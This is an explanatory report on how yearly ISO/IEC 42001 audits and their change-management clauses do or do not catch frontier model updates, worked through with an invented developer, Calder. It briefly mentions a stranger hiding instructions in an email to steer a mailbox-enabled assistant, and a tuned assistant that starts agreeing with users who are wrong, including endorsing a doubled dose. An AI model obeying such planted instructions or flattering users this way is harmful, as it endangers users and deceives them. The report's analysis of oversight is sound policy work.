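# Yearly ISO/IEC 42001 audits and the pace of frontier model releases

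## How the three-year certificate works and what counts as a model change

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing artificial intelligence inside an organisation, published in December 2023 by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). An organisation can hire an outside firm, called a certification body, to audit it against the standard and issue a certificate. The certificate lasts three years, and the certification body does a shorter audit about once a year. Frontier developers, the companies that train general-purpose models at or near the most capable level, release new models every few weeks or months. They also alter models already in use, sometimes without telling anyone. Whether the standard's requirements on change management and continual improvement catch the changes that matter for risk between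 audits depends partly on what the auditors examine and when.

### A standard for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 (ISO, 2023) defines a management system as the interacting parts of an organisation that set its policies and objectives, together with the processes for reaching them. In a company that trains models, this covers who can approve a launch, how staff assess risks beforehand, where they log incidents and when top management reviews the results. An AI management system (AIMS) applies this structure to AI. The standard's requirements range from leadership and planning to operation, internal audit and improvement, and follow the same clause structure as the older standards for quality (ISO 9001) and information security (ISO/IEC 27001). An annex lists controls, and each organisation writes a statement of applicability stating which ones it applies and why.

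In a product test, a tester gives one version of a model a fixed set of prompts and counts, say, how often it gives usable instructions for a weapon. The result applies to that version. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor instead asks whether the developer has a process for choosing such tests, whether staff followed it, and whether anyone acted on a bad result. The standard sets no pass mark for a model and doesn't prescribe the processes, so an organisation may build its risk management from other frameworks and its own experience. Two developers can therefore both conform while selling models that behave quite differently.

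Certification can apply to a product or a management system. *What is certification* (2021), from the International Accreditation Forum, a global association of accreditation bodies, describes product certification as verifying that a product meets specified requirements. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers a management system.

Separate standards govern the auditors. ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 applies to bodies that certify any management system. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, applies to bodies that certify AI management systems. ISO (2025) describes it as a supplement to 17021-1, so these bodies have to meet both, and accreditation bodies check that they do. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, the checklist that applicants to India's National Accreditation Board for Certification Bodies fill in, shows the clauses of the two standards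 side by side.

Much of what 42006 adds concerns auditors' competence and independence. Each auditor needs at least four years of full-time practical work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. An audit team leader needs experience of at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, though three information security audits are accepted instead until the end of 2027 at the latest. The certification body may not advise its clients on AI management or carry out their internal audits. Before the audit, it must ask the client which records, including source code and raw data, the client cannot show, and then decide whether it can audit the system adequately without them. It can therefore certify a developer whose source code its auditors have never seen, provided it judges the remaining evidence sufficient.

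### The audit cycle

The first audit has two stages. In stage 1 the auditors read the client's documents. According to IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9*, a set of slides from an American accreditation body, they also judge whether the client is ready for the main audit and whether it plans and performs internal audits and management reviews. Stage 2 examines whether the system works in practice, including performance against targets, control of the client's operations and management's responsibility for its own policies. Under 42006, the auditors must confirm at this point that the client follows its own policies, objectives and procedures, so these form a large part of what it is judged against.

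Stage 1 of the certification audit takes one to two days and stage 2 takes three to nine or more, with four to twelve weeks between them, according to *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* (Tamura, 2025), a guide by a manager at the certification body Schellman. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, a British certification body, gives two days as the usual length of stage 1 and requires at least one internal audit and one management review before the end of stage 2. LRQA also mentions functional testing on a representative sample, which is the closest either document comes to a product test. However, this testing covers documentation, controls and risk assessment processes, and LRQA does not describe a test of the model itself.

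After the audit, people who did not take part in it make the certification decision. The certification body must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity (a serious failure to meet a requirement). For a minor one, an acceptable plan to correct it is enough. If the certification body cannot verify the correction of a major nonconformity within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2 before recommending certification.

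The three years run from the decision. Surveillance audits, the shorter outside checks, follow in the first and second years, and a recertification audit comes in the third, before the certificate expires. Two rules fix the timing:

- The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision.
- The certification body must hold a surveillance audit at least once in every calendar year, except in years with a recertification.

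These rules are looser than "every twelve months". If a developer's certificate dates from 1 July 2026, its certification body could hold the first surveillance audit in January 2027 and the second in June 2028 and still satisfy both rules, leaving seventeen months with no scheduled outside audit. A body that plans around anniversaries would leave a much shorter gap, and some bodies audit much more often than the rules require. LRQA, for example, normally visits every six months.

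Accreditation bodies do hold to the minimum. In *Question 37.12 ISO 17021-1:2015, clause 9.1.3* (2019), European Accreditation, the association of Europe's accreditation bodies, considers a recertification audit that slips from 1 December to 15 January and so leaves a calendar year with no audit. It accepts this only as a documented exception, perhaps with the certificate suspended in the meantime, and the late audit does not push back the next one. An undated IAF answer, written for exceptional circumstances, was more lenient and let certification bodies postpone the first surveillance audit by up to six months beyond the usual twelve. After eighteen months with no surveillance activity, the certification body had to suspend the certificate, and lifting the suspension required at least a new stage 2 audit.

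Recertification covers the whole management system. The auditors review the past cycle's surveillance reports, and they may need to repeat stage 1 if the organisation, its system or the surrounding law has changed significantly. If the client still has a major nonconformity open when the certificate runs out, the certificate lapses. The client then has six months to finish the outstanding work, after which it needs at least another stage 2 audit. Certification bodies can also hold special audits outside this schedule, for instance after a complaint.

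### Surveillance audits and sampling

For most of the certificate's life, then, the surveillance audit is the outside check that counts. Under 17021-1 each one must take in:

- internal audits and management review
- what the client did about nonconformities from the previous audit
- complaints handling
- whether the management system achieves the client's objectives and its intended results
- progress on planned improvements
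- continuing control of operations
- any changes
- the client's use of certification marks and its references to being certified

The seventh item is the one that bears on model releases, since "review of any changes" could on its face include a new model. Under the supplementary text in 42006, which is narrower, one purpose of surveillance is to consider how changes in the client's organisation have altered the management system. LRQA reads the duty similarly. Its auditors consider changes to the system, which may have followed from changes in the client's activities, products or services. On this reading, the auditor considers a new model through its effects on policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. The surveillance report must note significant changes since the last audit and the current version of the statement of applicability. The certification body must also adapt its surveillance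 programme to the risks of the client's AI systems and justify the result, which gives a conscientious auditor room to ask for more.

Surveillance audits are short. Tamura puts them at a third of the time of the initial certification review, and at two to five or more days. The fraction is only rough, since a third of Schellman's four to eleven days for the initial review would be about 1.3 to 3.7 days. The length depends on how many staff fall within the scope. The general factors that 17021-1 lists for setting audit time include complexity, the technological context and the risks of the client's products, but not the number of model versions since the last visit. A developer that ships two hundred changes in a year could well get an audit of the same length as one that ships twenty.

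Auditors cope with this by sampling. The first audit covers every applicable control, but the evidence for each comes from selected records, interviews and observations. In surveillance audits, Tamura writes, auditors often sample the controls too. The audit team must tell the client that its evidence rests on a sample, both at the closing meeting and in the written report. LRQA warns its clients that a clean finding in an area does not mean the area has no problems.

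Suppose a developer logged 200 model changes in a year and approved five of them without the risk assessment its own procedure requires. An auditor who picked ten of the 200 records at random would have about a 23% chance of including at least one of those five. Auditors need not pick at random, and one who chose the changes with the greatest potential for harm would do better. They might also do worse, because the developer compiles the log and LRQA normally agrees the themes of a surveillance visit with the client at the previous visit.

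Keeping a certificate also takes less scrutiny than getting one. The certification body can maintain it based on the audit team leader's positive conclusion, without a second decision by people outside the team, unless something has come up that could lead to suspension or withdrawal.

### What the certificate leaves out

The certificate lists the client, the scope of activities, products and services, the effective and expiry dates, and the edition of the standard. For AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42006 adds the version of the statement of applicability, which is a list of controls, and a notice that the certificate does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. The rules do not require a model version, so a certificate can stay unchanged while the developer replaces every model it sells.

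A certified developer may advertise that its AI management system is certified, but it may not put the certification mark on a product or use the mark in any other way that people could take to mean the product conforms. Statements on packaging or in accompanying information must not imply that a product, process or service is itself certified. A separate product scheme could provide that certification, and ISO notes that ISO/IEC 42006 can form part of such schemes.

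Outsiders also see little of the audit. On request, the certification body will say whether a certificate is in force and what its scope is, but it must keep everything else it learns confidential unless the client has made it public, the client agrees to its release, or the law requires disclosure. A customer cannot tell from the certificate whether anyone audited a particular model update.

### Kinds of model change

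In its introduction to ISO/IEC 42001, ISO singles out AI systems that keep learning while in use, because their behaviour changes as people use them. Frontier models mostly change when their developers update them. A model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine what it does, normally stay fixed until the developer replaces them. The developer also adds standing instructions, filters, the software that runs the model and sometimes tools for the model to use. The developer can change any of these parts separately, and users may notice a difference without knowing which part changed.

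The most visible change is a new release, which is a model or version that the developer announces under its own name or number. For example, a company whose flagship is version 4 publishes version 5, with a launch page and a new entry in the price list.

Developers also change the model version behind a name without changing the name. A snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model, and an alias is a name that the developer can point to different snapshots over time. Suppose a hospital's booking software calls an alias that points to the February snapshot, and in June the developer points it to the May snapshot. Patients then get answers from a different model, although nobody at the hospital has edited any code. If the hospital itself held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, 42006 would require the auditors to make sure that its risk assessment covers such outside services.

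Further training changes an existing model's weights. A developer might train its assistant on users' ratings to make it friendlier, and find that it also agrees more often with people who are wrong. The developer can ship the result as a new release, as a new snapshot behind an alias, or under the old name without notice.

A developer can also change a model's behavior without retraining it, for example by editing the system prompt, the text placed before every conversation to steer the model. An employee who wants shorter replies could take a few minutes to add a two-sentence limit, and answers about medicines could then lose their warnings.

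A safety filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that screens requests or answers and blocks some of them. If students complain that it rejects their chemistry homework, the developer may raise the score at which it blocks. The filter then lets more homework through, and it may also let through more questions about poisons.

Serving software runs the model on the developer's chips. To serve more users per chip, engineers might store the weights at lower numerical precision, and the model may then make slightly different choices, including about what to refuse. A developer can easily leave such changes out of a risk review because they look like cost savings or routine maintenance.

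Adding a tool can change what a model can do without changing its weights. A chat assistant with access to the user's mailbox can send a message to the wrong person, and a stranger can try to steer it by hiding instructions in an email. The developer can learn little about either problem from tests it ran before adding the mailbox.

Any of these except a new release, which is announced by definition, can be a silent update, a change that users do not hear about when the developer makes it. A change matters for safety if it is risk-relevant, meaning that it alters how likely or how severe harm is. The size of a change is a poor guide to its risk, because a release with a large launch may be a cheaper copy of an older model and add almost no risk, while changing one number in a filter may add a good deal. An auditor who arrives months later will mostly see these changes as entries in the developer's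 own records, and will find no entry to sample for a change that the developer did not treat as one.

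## What ISO/IEC 42001 requires of a developer when a model changes

Auditors work mainly from the developer's own records, so an audit depends heavily on which changes the standard requires the developer to assess and record. ISO sells the text, but the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024), India's adoption, reproduces the 2023 edition without deviations. That edition is still current, and SIST's *Information technology* (2026), the Slovenian version, also adopts it.

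Every certified organisation must meet the requirements in clauses 4 to 10 of ISO/IEC 42001, but it can leave out any of the 38 controls in Annex A if it justifies doing so. Annex B gives guidance on implementing each control and contains most of the standard's specific wording about model updates. It is labelled "normative", which normally means binding, but an organisation only has to consider the guidance and needn't document or justify ignoring any of it.

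Sigman, who works on ISO certifications at Schellman, writes in *ISO 42001* (2025) that surveillance audits concentrate on clauses 8 to 10 and a sample of the controls. Clause 6.3, the only one with "changes" in its title, is outside that focus.

| Clause or control | What it applies to | What triggers it | Record it must leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 Planning of changes | The management system | The organisation sees a need to change the system | None named |
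| 8.1 Operational control | Processes, and "changes" of an unstated kind | A planned change, or an unintended one | Enough to give confidence that processes ran as planned |
| 8.2 Risk assessment | AI risks | A planned date, or a significant change, proposed or already made | Results of every assessment |
| 8.3 Risk treatment | AI risks | A new risk that needs treatment, or a treatment that doesn't work | Results of every treatment |
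| 8.4 Impact assessment | An AI system's effects on people and societies | A planned date, or a proposed significant change | Results of every assessment |
| 9.1 Monitoring | Whatever the organisation chooses to measure | A schedule that the organisation sets | Evidence of the results |
| 9.2 Internal audit | The management system | A planned date | Evidence of the audit programme and its results |
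| 9.3 Management review | The management system | A planned date | Evidence of the results |
| 10.1 Continual improvement | The management system | None (the duty is constant) | None named |
| 10.2 Corrective action | Any unmet requirement | A nonconformity | The nonconformity, the actions taken and their results |
| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | An AI system | Criteria that the organisation specifies | The measures and the criteria |
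| A.6.2.5 Deployment | An AI system | A deployment | A deployment plan |
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | An AI system | None (the duty lasts while the system runs) | A description of monitoring, repairs, updates and support |
| A.6.2.8 Event logs | An AI system | Use of the system, at a minimum | The logs |

In almost every row, the organisation itself decides whether the trigger has occurred. The main exception is corrective action, because an outside auditor can also record a nonconformity.

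The standard requires risk assessments, impact assessments, internal audits and management reviews at "planned intervals", which the organisation chooses. A developer that planned one risk assessment every three years would meet the letter of clause 8.2. But the certification cycle makes internal audits and management reviews roughly yearly, because surveillance auditors have to look at both. Surveillance audits do not have to cover risk assessments, although an auditor checking the control of operations would probably ask for them.

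### Changes to the management system and changes to a model

Clause 6.3, a single sentence, requires an organisation that determines its AI management system needs to change to make the change "in a planned manner". Moving the final sign-off on launches from a safety committee to a product director is a change to the system, so the clause applies. Replacing one model with another under the same sign-off rules doesn't change the system. A new model can still lead to a change, for example when a developer has to set up a new testing team for its first model that can operate a computer. The clause then covers setting up the team, but not the model itself.

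The verb "determine" also limits what an auditor can demand. ISO's *Harmonized structure for MSS with guidance for use* (2023), a draft guide to the wording shared by all ISO management system standards, advises committees that "determine" does not specifically require documented evidence. On that advice, a developer that looks at a new model and concludes that its management system needs no change does not have to record that conclusion.

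Clause 8.1 is more likely to cover a model change. It requires the organisation to "control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended changes", and to act to mitigate any adverse effects as necessary. The sentence doesn't specify what is being changed, so it could mean changes to the management system, the processes or the AI systems themselves.

A narrow reading has some official support. ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard, has a nearly identical clause, and ISO/IEC's (2017) guidance on it treats planned and unintended changes as changes to the security management system. But that guidance is for a different standard, and it is getting old. A revision began in May 2024, according to *Information technology*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body.

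The text of ISO/IEC 42001 supports a broad reading. Its definition of a management system includes "operation" among the elements, and clause 8.1 requires the organisation to implement its chosen life-cycle controls, which concern AI systems. A frontier developer's operations consist largely of training and serving models, so it would be odd if the clause on controlling operations covered a new meeting schedule but not new model weights. The broad reading therefore seems better for such a company, but an auditor could defend either reading.

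On the broad reading, the security guidance suggests what "control" might involve. For a planned change, the organisation assigns tasks, responsibilities and deadlines, checks that staff carry out the change as planned, and keeps records of this. For an unintended change, it works out whether harm has occurred or could occur, and records its response. None of these steps involves measuring how a model behaves, and a developer with ordinary software engineering habits would already do most of the steps for planned changes through its ticketing system.

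A silent update counts as a planned change, because the developer usually plans it carefully and just doesn't tell users. Its side effects are harder to classify, because the clause covers the consequences of unintended changes but doesn't mention unintended consequences of planned ones. If further training to make an assistant friendlier also makes it agree with people who are wrong, a sensible auditor could call that shift an unintended change in its own right, but the developer can review it only if somebody notices it.

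### Who decides that a change is significant

Clauses 8.2 and 8.4 have the most bearing on model updates. Clause 8.2 requires the organisation to assess AI risks "at planned intervals or when significant changes are proposed or occur". The assessment must consider consequences for the organisation, individuals and societies, estimate their likelihood where applicable, and compare the result with the organisation's own risk criteria. Clause 8.4 requires impact assessments, which examine how a system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect people and societies.

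The trigger in clause 8.4 is slightly narrower than the one in 8.2, since it covers significant changes that are "proposed to occur", not ones that have already occurred. Suppose an engineer finds in May that a cost-saving change to the serving software in March made a model refuse fewer dangerous requests. Clause 8.2 applies if the change is significant. Clause 8.4 arguably doesn't, because nobody proposed the change in behaviour, so the impact assessment could wait for its next planned date. This may be a drafting accident, but an auditor has to apply the wording as written.

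Few auditors would accept a very literal reading of the "or" as a choice, under which an organisation with a fixed schedule never has to respond to changes. But the security guidance has a milder version of this gap. The organisation should determine which significant changes require an additional risk assessment, so some may not get one. ISO/IEC also recommends a broad security risk assessment at least once a year, and ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent recommendation.

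Neither "significant" nor "change" is among the standard's 26 definitions, although it also takes over the AI vocabulary of a separate standard, ISO/IEC 22989. The nearest thing to a meaning is in Annex B, in the guidance on impact assessments (B.5.2). The organisation's procedures should set out the circumstances that call for an assessment. These can include:

- the criticality of the system's intended purpose and context, or significant changes to these
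- the complexity of the technology and the level of automation, or significant changes to these
- the sensitivity of the data types and sources that the system processes, or significant changes to these

The guidance's list helps a hospital that starts using a scheduling tool to rank patients by urgency. It helps less with a general-purpose assistant whose behaviour shifts while its purpose, automation and data stay the same, because behaviour isn't on the list, though the list is explicitly open-ended. The guidance also uses the word "significant" to explain when an assessment is due, so the organisation still has to decide what counts as significant, though for a smaller set of things.

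The organisation decides whether a change needs a risk assessment. The standard doesn't assign this decision to any role, so it can fall to a safety committee, a product manager or the engineer who made the change. Designated management must approve the risk treatment plan and accept the remaining risks, but only after an assessment. Clause 8.2 requires the organisation to keep the results of every assessment, but no clause requires it to record a decision that a change was too minor to assess. The guidance on technical documentation (B.6.2.7) comes closest, recommending procedures for operational changes that include "internal evaluations on the type of change".

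There are decent reasons for leaving the threshold open. No single threshold would suit every organisation that provides or uses AI, from a small firm with one chatbot to a company that trains frontier models, and the standard is for all of them. Another reason is that ISO/IEC's (2021) rules for new management system standards include, under "Exclusions", the question of whether the proposed scope contains product specifications, test methods or performance levels. A definition such as "any update that raises the rate of harmful answers by one percentage point" would look very much like a performance level.

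The drawback is that the developer sets the threshold for reviewing its own work. Clause 8.1 requires criteria for the organisation's processes, so an auditor could argue that a risk assessment process is incomplete without a rule for when it starts. Once the developer has written a rule, auditors can record a nonconformity if staff don't follow it. But this rewards vague rules, because a procedure that demands an assessment for every change to the weights gives the auditor many more chances to find a breach than one that mentions "major new models".

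A developer often can't tell whether a change matters for risk until it has tested the changed model, and testing is a large part of the risk assessment. If the threshold for a new assessment depends on things staff can see in advance, such as the amount of training or whether the model gets a new name, small changes with large effects will fall below it. A developer could avoid this by running a short, fixed set of safety tests on every change and starting a full assessment whenever a score differs from the previous one. The standard doesn't require this approach, but it allows it, and fixed tests fit its requirement that repeated assessments give "consistent, valid and comparable" results.

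Risk treatment (8.3) mostly follows from risk assessment, since its first trigger is an assessment that finds a new risk. However, the developer must also verify that its treatments work, and review any that don't, whether or not anything has changed. For example, if its treatment for questions about poisons is a safety filter, it has to check that the filter works. A check in April might reveal that somebody raised the score at which the filter blocks a question in March, even if nobody classed that as a significant change. As usual, the developer chooses when to check.

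### Checks on a schedule

Clause 9.1 leaves the organisation to decide what to monitor, which methods to use, and when to measure and analyse the results. It applies to models as well as management, because the standard's definition of "performance" covers the results of using AI systems and those of the management system. Under this clause, a developer could run the same thousand prompts through its live assistant every night, or it could just track the percentage of staff who have finished their training. Both produce evidence of results, so an auditor would need to cite another requirement to object to the second.

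Internal audits check whether the management system conforms and works. In planning them, the organisation must consider the importance of the processes concerned and the results of earlier audits, but the standard doesn't list recent model changes as a factor. An internal auditor could still sample the change log, probably with more time and better access than an outsider. The same threshold would apply, though, because internal auditors check partly against the organisation's own requirements.

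Top management's review has a longer list of inputs, including changes in external and internal issues and trends in nonconformities, monitoring results and audit results. A new competitor or a new law is clearly an external issue. A model update might count as an internal issue if someone thinks it important enough to put on the agenda. The review must produce decisions about improvement and changes to the management system, but it does not have to approve or reject a model.

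### Life-cycle controls

The controls in section A.6.2 of Annex A cover AI systems, so they relate more directly to models. The developer must document requirements for new AI systems and for "material enhancements" to existing ones (A.6.2.2). The standard does not define "material" either. The developer must also define how it verifies and validates a system, and specify criteria for using those measures (A.6.2.4). It must write a deployment plan and ensure that "appropriate requirements" are met before deployment (A.6.2.5).

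This last control, A.6.2.5, is the standard's nearest equivalent to a release gate. Clause 8.2 calls for a risk assessment when somebody proposes a significant change, but it doesn't require the developer to finish the assessment before launch. A.6.2.5 requires the developer to meet its own release criteria before launch. Annex B suggests test results, performance metrics, user testing and management approval as criteria. It also notes that a developer may deploy the software and the model separately, so a new model behind an old interface is a deployment that a careful developer would plan for.

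The guidance on running a system (B.6.2.6) addresses silent updates even more directly. The developer should have a process for updates, which can include changes in functionality, that covers the components affected, the schedule and "information to users on what is included in the update". The guidance also warns that a system's performance can change even when it doesn't learn in use, usually because its input data have changed. Elsewhere Annex B recommends recording changes to a system in operation and planning for failures, for instance by being able to roll back to an earlier version. A developer that followed all of this guidance would make few silent updates, but the control itself only requires the developer to define and document how it handles monitoring, repairs, updates and support.

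Event logs (A.6.2.8) record details of a system's use, such as the time of each use, the data it worked on and any outputs outside the intended range. The examples in Annex B don't include the model version. If a log omits it, an investigator might see that the outputs changed but not be able to tell which version produced them.

The phrase "change management" appears in only one of the 38 controls, A.4.6, which requires the organisation to document the people and skills it uses for change management and other tasks. The Annex B guidance on development processes lists "change control" without explaining it. Auditors looking for a general change management requirement have to assemble one from clauses 6.3, 8.1, 8.2 and 8.4 and the life-cycle controls.

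### Two changes at one developer

Calder is an invented developer with the audit dates from the earlier example: a certificate from 1 July 2026 and surveillance audits in January 2027 and June 2028. It carries out its planned risk assessments and management reviews every December. In February 2027, Calder further trains Calder 4, the model in its assistant, on users' ratings and releases the result under the same name without announcing the change. In September 2027, it launches a flagship model, Calder 5, which replaces Calder 4 in the assistant.

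The flagship is the easy case. Calder's staff will have proposed the launch months ahead, with a budget and a date, and an auditor would be very unlikely to accept that it wasn't a significant change. Clauses 8.2 and 8.4 therefore require a risk assessment and an impact assessment. If Calder adopted the relevant controls, it also has to document requirements for the new system, verify it and write a deployment plan. If the launch requires new teams or new approval rules, clause 6.3 applies as well. In June 2028 the auditors can ask for all these documents and would easily notice a gap.

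The February training is where the readings diverge.

On the strongest reading, several of the standard's requirements apply to the update. New weights are a planned change in operations, so Calder must control it under clause 8.1. The users' ratings are a new source of data, and one could stretch the guidance in B.5.2 to make that a significant change, which brings in clauses 8.2 and 8.4. Calder's own procedure might also list any change to the weights as significant, which would make that stretch unnecessary. The training is a material enhancement, so Calder documents what it is supposed to achieve. Calder then tests the new version against its release criteria before deployment, finds that it agrees with false claims more often than the old one, and holds it back. If Calder does release the new version, it tells users what the update contains. By June 2028 the auditors have a full set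 of records to sample.

Under the weakest reading, clause 6.3 doesn't apply because Calder's policies, roles and procedures are the same in March as they were in January. Clause 8.1 doesn't apply either if it covers only changes to the management system, and if it covers all changes, Calder controlled this one with an engineering ticket, an owner and a date. The product team regards the training as routine tuning because the model's name, purpose, users and level of automation haven't changed. Tuning isn't "significant" under Calder's procedure, and it isn't a "material enhancement". The deployment plan written at Calder 4's launch allows for periodic updates. Calder does no risk or impact assessment and doesn't record the decision to skip them.

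The dates make this worse because no planned risk assessment covers the February version. Calder's assessments take place in December 2026 and December 2027, but that version is in service only from February to September 2027, and by the second assessment the assistant is running on Calder 5. The outside auditors arrive sixteen months after the change. If the ticket is in their sample, they ask why there was no assessment, and Calder shows them the procedure it followed.

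The weakest reading could arise without bad faith, if a product team sees further training as maintenance and the threshold was written with launches in mind. It goes against the standard's stated concern with systems whose behaviour changes in use, and an auditor with experience of machine learning might well object that Calder's threshold leaves out an obvious source of risk. But the auditor would have to argue that Calder's criteria are inadequate, which is harder than pointing to a missing document.

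The two outcomes differ mostly because of one line in Calder's procedures. If that line counts every change to the weights as significant, the February training gets an assessment under any reading. But a two-sentence edit to the system prompt or a new blocking score in a filter still would not trigger one under that line, because neither changes the weights.

### Whether continual improvement would catch what change management misses

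One could reply that the standard doesn't rely on change management alone. Clause 10.1 also requires the organisation to "continually improve the suitability, adequacy and effectiveness" of its management system, which should include fixing the gap in Calder's procedure.

Clause 10.1 is one sentence, with no trigger, deadline or record. Improvement depends on somebody acting on information from monitoring, audits or reviews, so the clause doesn't help with a harmful update that none of these has picked up. Suppose Calder's main measure is the share of answers that users rate highly, and the share rises from 80% to 84% after the February training. Top management sees the trend at the December review and is pleased. The standard defines continual improvement as "recurring activity to enhance performance", and performance includes the results of using AI systems. The February training therefore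 counts as continual improvement on Calder's chosen measure.

Calder could discover the problem the next morning if it ran a nightly test of how often the assistant accepts false claims. That test would be monitoring under clause 9.1, however, and Calder would have to think of running it.

Problems can also surface through reports from people. Control A.8.3 requires a way for users and other outsiders to report adverse impacts, and A.3.3 requires a process for reporting concerns, which under Annex B's guidance should be available to employees and contractors. Suppose a pharmacist writes in April that the assistant now agrees with patients who want to double their dose. Calder must then decide whether it has a nonconformity, because only a nonconformity triggers the corrective action in clause 10.2. The definition is broad. A nonconformity is an unmet requirement, and a requirement can be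 an expectation that is "generally implied" by common practice. People generally expect an assistant not to endorse a dangerous dose, but a company could also log the message as product feedback, and that decision is again its own.

If Calder treats it as a nonconformity, clause 10.2 applies, which is the most demanding of the improvement clauses. Calder has to correct the problem, deal with the consequences, find the cause, look for similar cases and check that the fix worked. The cause is a threshold that exempted further training. If Calder investigated thoroughly, it would change the threshold and re-test other models it had tuned in the same way. This is the best argument for continual improvement, and a good one, since a single failure can lead to a better rule for every later update. But the process depends on the pharmacist, and it starts about two months after patients began getting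 the bad answers.

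## What the certification body must be told and can do between audits

Calder's auditors would arrive sixteen months after the February training, but a certification body can learn about a change in other ways. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for all bodies that certify management systems, requires clients to report some changes immediately. It also allows the certification body to ask questions, visit at short notice and suspend a certificate. The April 2026 edition of the NABCB checklist gives the wording of these rules and ISO/IEC 42006's additions for AI.

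### The duty to report changes

Clause 8.5.3 of ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certification body to have a legally enforceable arrangement, in practice a term in its contract, under which the client reports certain matters "without delay". The test is whether a matter may affect the management system's capability to keep meeting the standard. The clause gives five examples of changes that could:

- legal, commercial or organisational status, or ownership
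- organisation and management, such as key managers, decision-makers or technical staff
- contact address and sites
- the scope of operations under the certified management system
- major changes to the management system and processes

The certification body must then "take action as appropriate", so it chooses the response.

The clause covers every kind of management system, and none of its examples concerns the client's products. Calder would clearly have to report a new owner or a new head of safety. Whether it has to report a new model depends on the last two examples and on the test itself.

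The case for reporting is easiest to make when a model can do something new. Suppose Calder's certificate covers the development of text assistants, and Calder 5 can also operate a computer. Calder's operations then extend beyond the certified scope. ISO/IEC 42006 supports this argument because it requires the scope to include all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and the statement of applicability defines the scope. If Calder has to add a control for the new model, it has to change that statement and therefore, arguably, its scope. A new model can also force a major change in processes, such as an extra approval stage before launch. The threshold for reporting is low, because a developer must report anything that "may" affect the management system. A developer whose old safety tests are too easy for its new model has some reason to doubt that its management system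 still conforms.

The case against reporting is that the test concerns the management system, which Calder set up to handle new models. If Calder launches one under its existing procedures, the system is working as intended. Calder 5 would then be like a new car from a carmaker with a certified quality system, where the product is different but the company is as able to meet the standard as before. The scope on a certificate can also be broad enough ("development and provision of AI models") to cover every model the company will ever make. In addition, a developer that reported every update could send hundreds of notices a year, and the staff who received them might stop reading them.

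The case against having to report an ordinary release seems stronger, because all five examples concern the organisation and the word "major" limits the one about processes. But a developer would take a risk by not reporting a release that needed new controls or went beyond the scope on its certificate.

If Calder decides that Calder 5 goes beyond the scope of its certificate, it can apply for an extension. The certification body must review the application and decide what audit work the application requires, but it may do that work during the next surveillance audit. An application in September 2027 could therefore wait until June 2028. In the meantime, Calder may not imply that its certificate covers the new activity.

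A silent update is very unlikely to count as reportable. The February training changed neither Calder's scope nor its processes, and Calder regarded it as routine tuning. This could change if Calder later found that its procedure had let a harmful update through without an assessment. That would be a fault in the management system, and a serious one would be reportable. The duty to report would then start in April at the earliest, after the pharmacist's message, and only if Calder recognized from the message that its procedure had failed.

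What clients report depends on their contracts. PJR's *Beyond The Audit*, a leaflet from an American certification body, sorts the relevant changes into legal, operational and physical ones. Operational changes include the number of employees, and physical changes include fire damage to a site, but no group covers how a product behaves. Calder would probably tell such a certification body about fifty new sales staff but not about new weights in a model with millions of users.

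PJR takes no action on reported changes it considers insignificant. For a significant change, it writes a contract amendment that both sides approve. Its terms require written notice of "material changes" and list the changes that count as material. A certification body could add new models, or any change to the weights of a model in service, to its own list. Clause 8.5.3 allows this because the changes it names are only examples, and the addition would settle whether clients that signed must report them. But a developer who disliked the term could look for a certification body without it.

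### Duties and options of the certification body

| Step | When it applies | Duty or option |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a reported change | The client gives notice | Duty, but the certification body chooses the response |
| Take changes into account when planning surveillance | Throughout the cycle | Duty |
| Ask questions, request documents, read the client's website | At any time | Option |
| Audit at short notice or unannounced | A complaint, a change or a suspension | Option |
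| Examine a complaint about a certified client | Someone complains | Duty |
| Review a request for a wider scope | The client applies | Duty, but the certification body decides how much to audit |
| Audit more often than once a year | At any time | Option |
| Suspend the certificate | Persistent or serious failure, refusal of required audits, or the client's own request | Duty |
| Remove part of the scope | Persistent or serious failure in that part | Duty |
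| Use a cycle other than three years | An industry scheme specifies one | Option for the scheme only |

Most of the duties between audits arise when someone else acts, such as when a client gives notice or a customer complains. Most steps a certification body can take on its own initiative are optional.

The certification body's cheapest option is to request Calder's change log every month, along with the risk assessments for two or three entries. It may also review what the client publishes about its operations, so it could learn about Calder 5 from Calder's website on launch day without being notified. The February training wouldn't appear on the website, and it would appear in the log only as an engineering ticket, but a reviewer with machine learning experience could notice the ticket in March 2027 and ask about it. These checks can't replace the yearly audit, because surveillance must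 include on-site auditing, which can include remote access to electronic records.

Short-notice audits are also optional. ISO/IEC 17021-1 says they "may be necessary" to investigate complaints, respond to changes or follow up a suspension, but no event obliges the certification body to hold one. It must tell clients in advance the conditions under which it will hold them, and it could include the release of any new flagship model. It must also choose the auditors with extra care, since the client has no chance to object to them.

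PJR prefers to assess reported changes at the next scheduled audit, and holds a short-notice audit only if that isn't possible. A short-notice audit samples the change, usually with the same meetings, interviews and document reviews as a scheduled one. If Calder's certification body audited Calder 5 in October 2027, it would ask for the risk assessment and deployment plan eight months earlier than planned. But auditors who came in March 2027 to look at the February training would still have to judge Calder against ISO/IEC 42001 and Calder's own procedures, and Calder would still show them the threshold that exempted it.

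A complaint is more likely to get the February training examined. If the pharmacist writes to the certification body as well as to Calder, the certification body must gather and verify the information it needs, consider whether Calder's management system is effective, and pass a valid complaint on to Calder. People not previously involved must make or approve the decision. ISO/IEC 42006 requires audit teams to be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harm people back to the responsible parts of the management system, a skill this complaint would call for. The certification body could have auditors at Calder by June 2027, a year before the scheduled audit. But the pharmacist would have to know that Calder has a certificate and who issued it, and most people who use a chat assistant don't know either.

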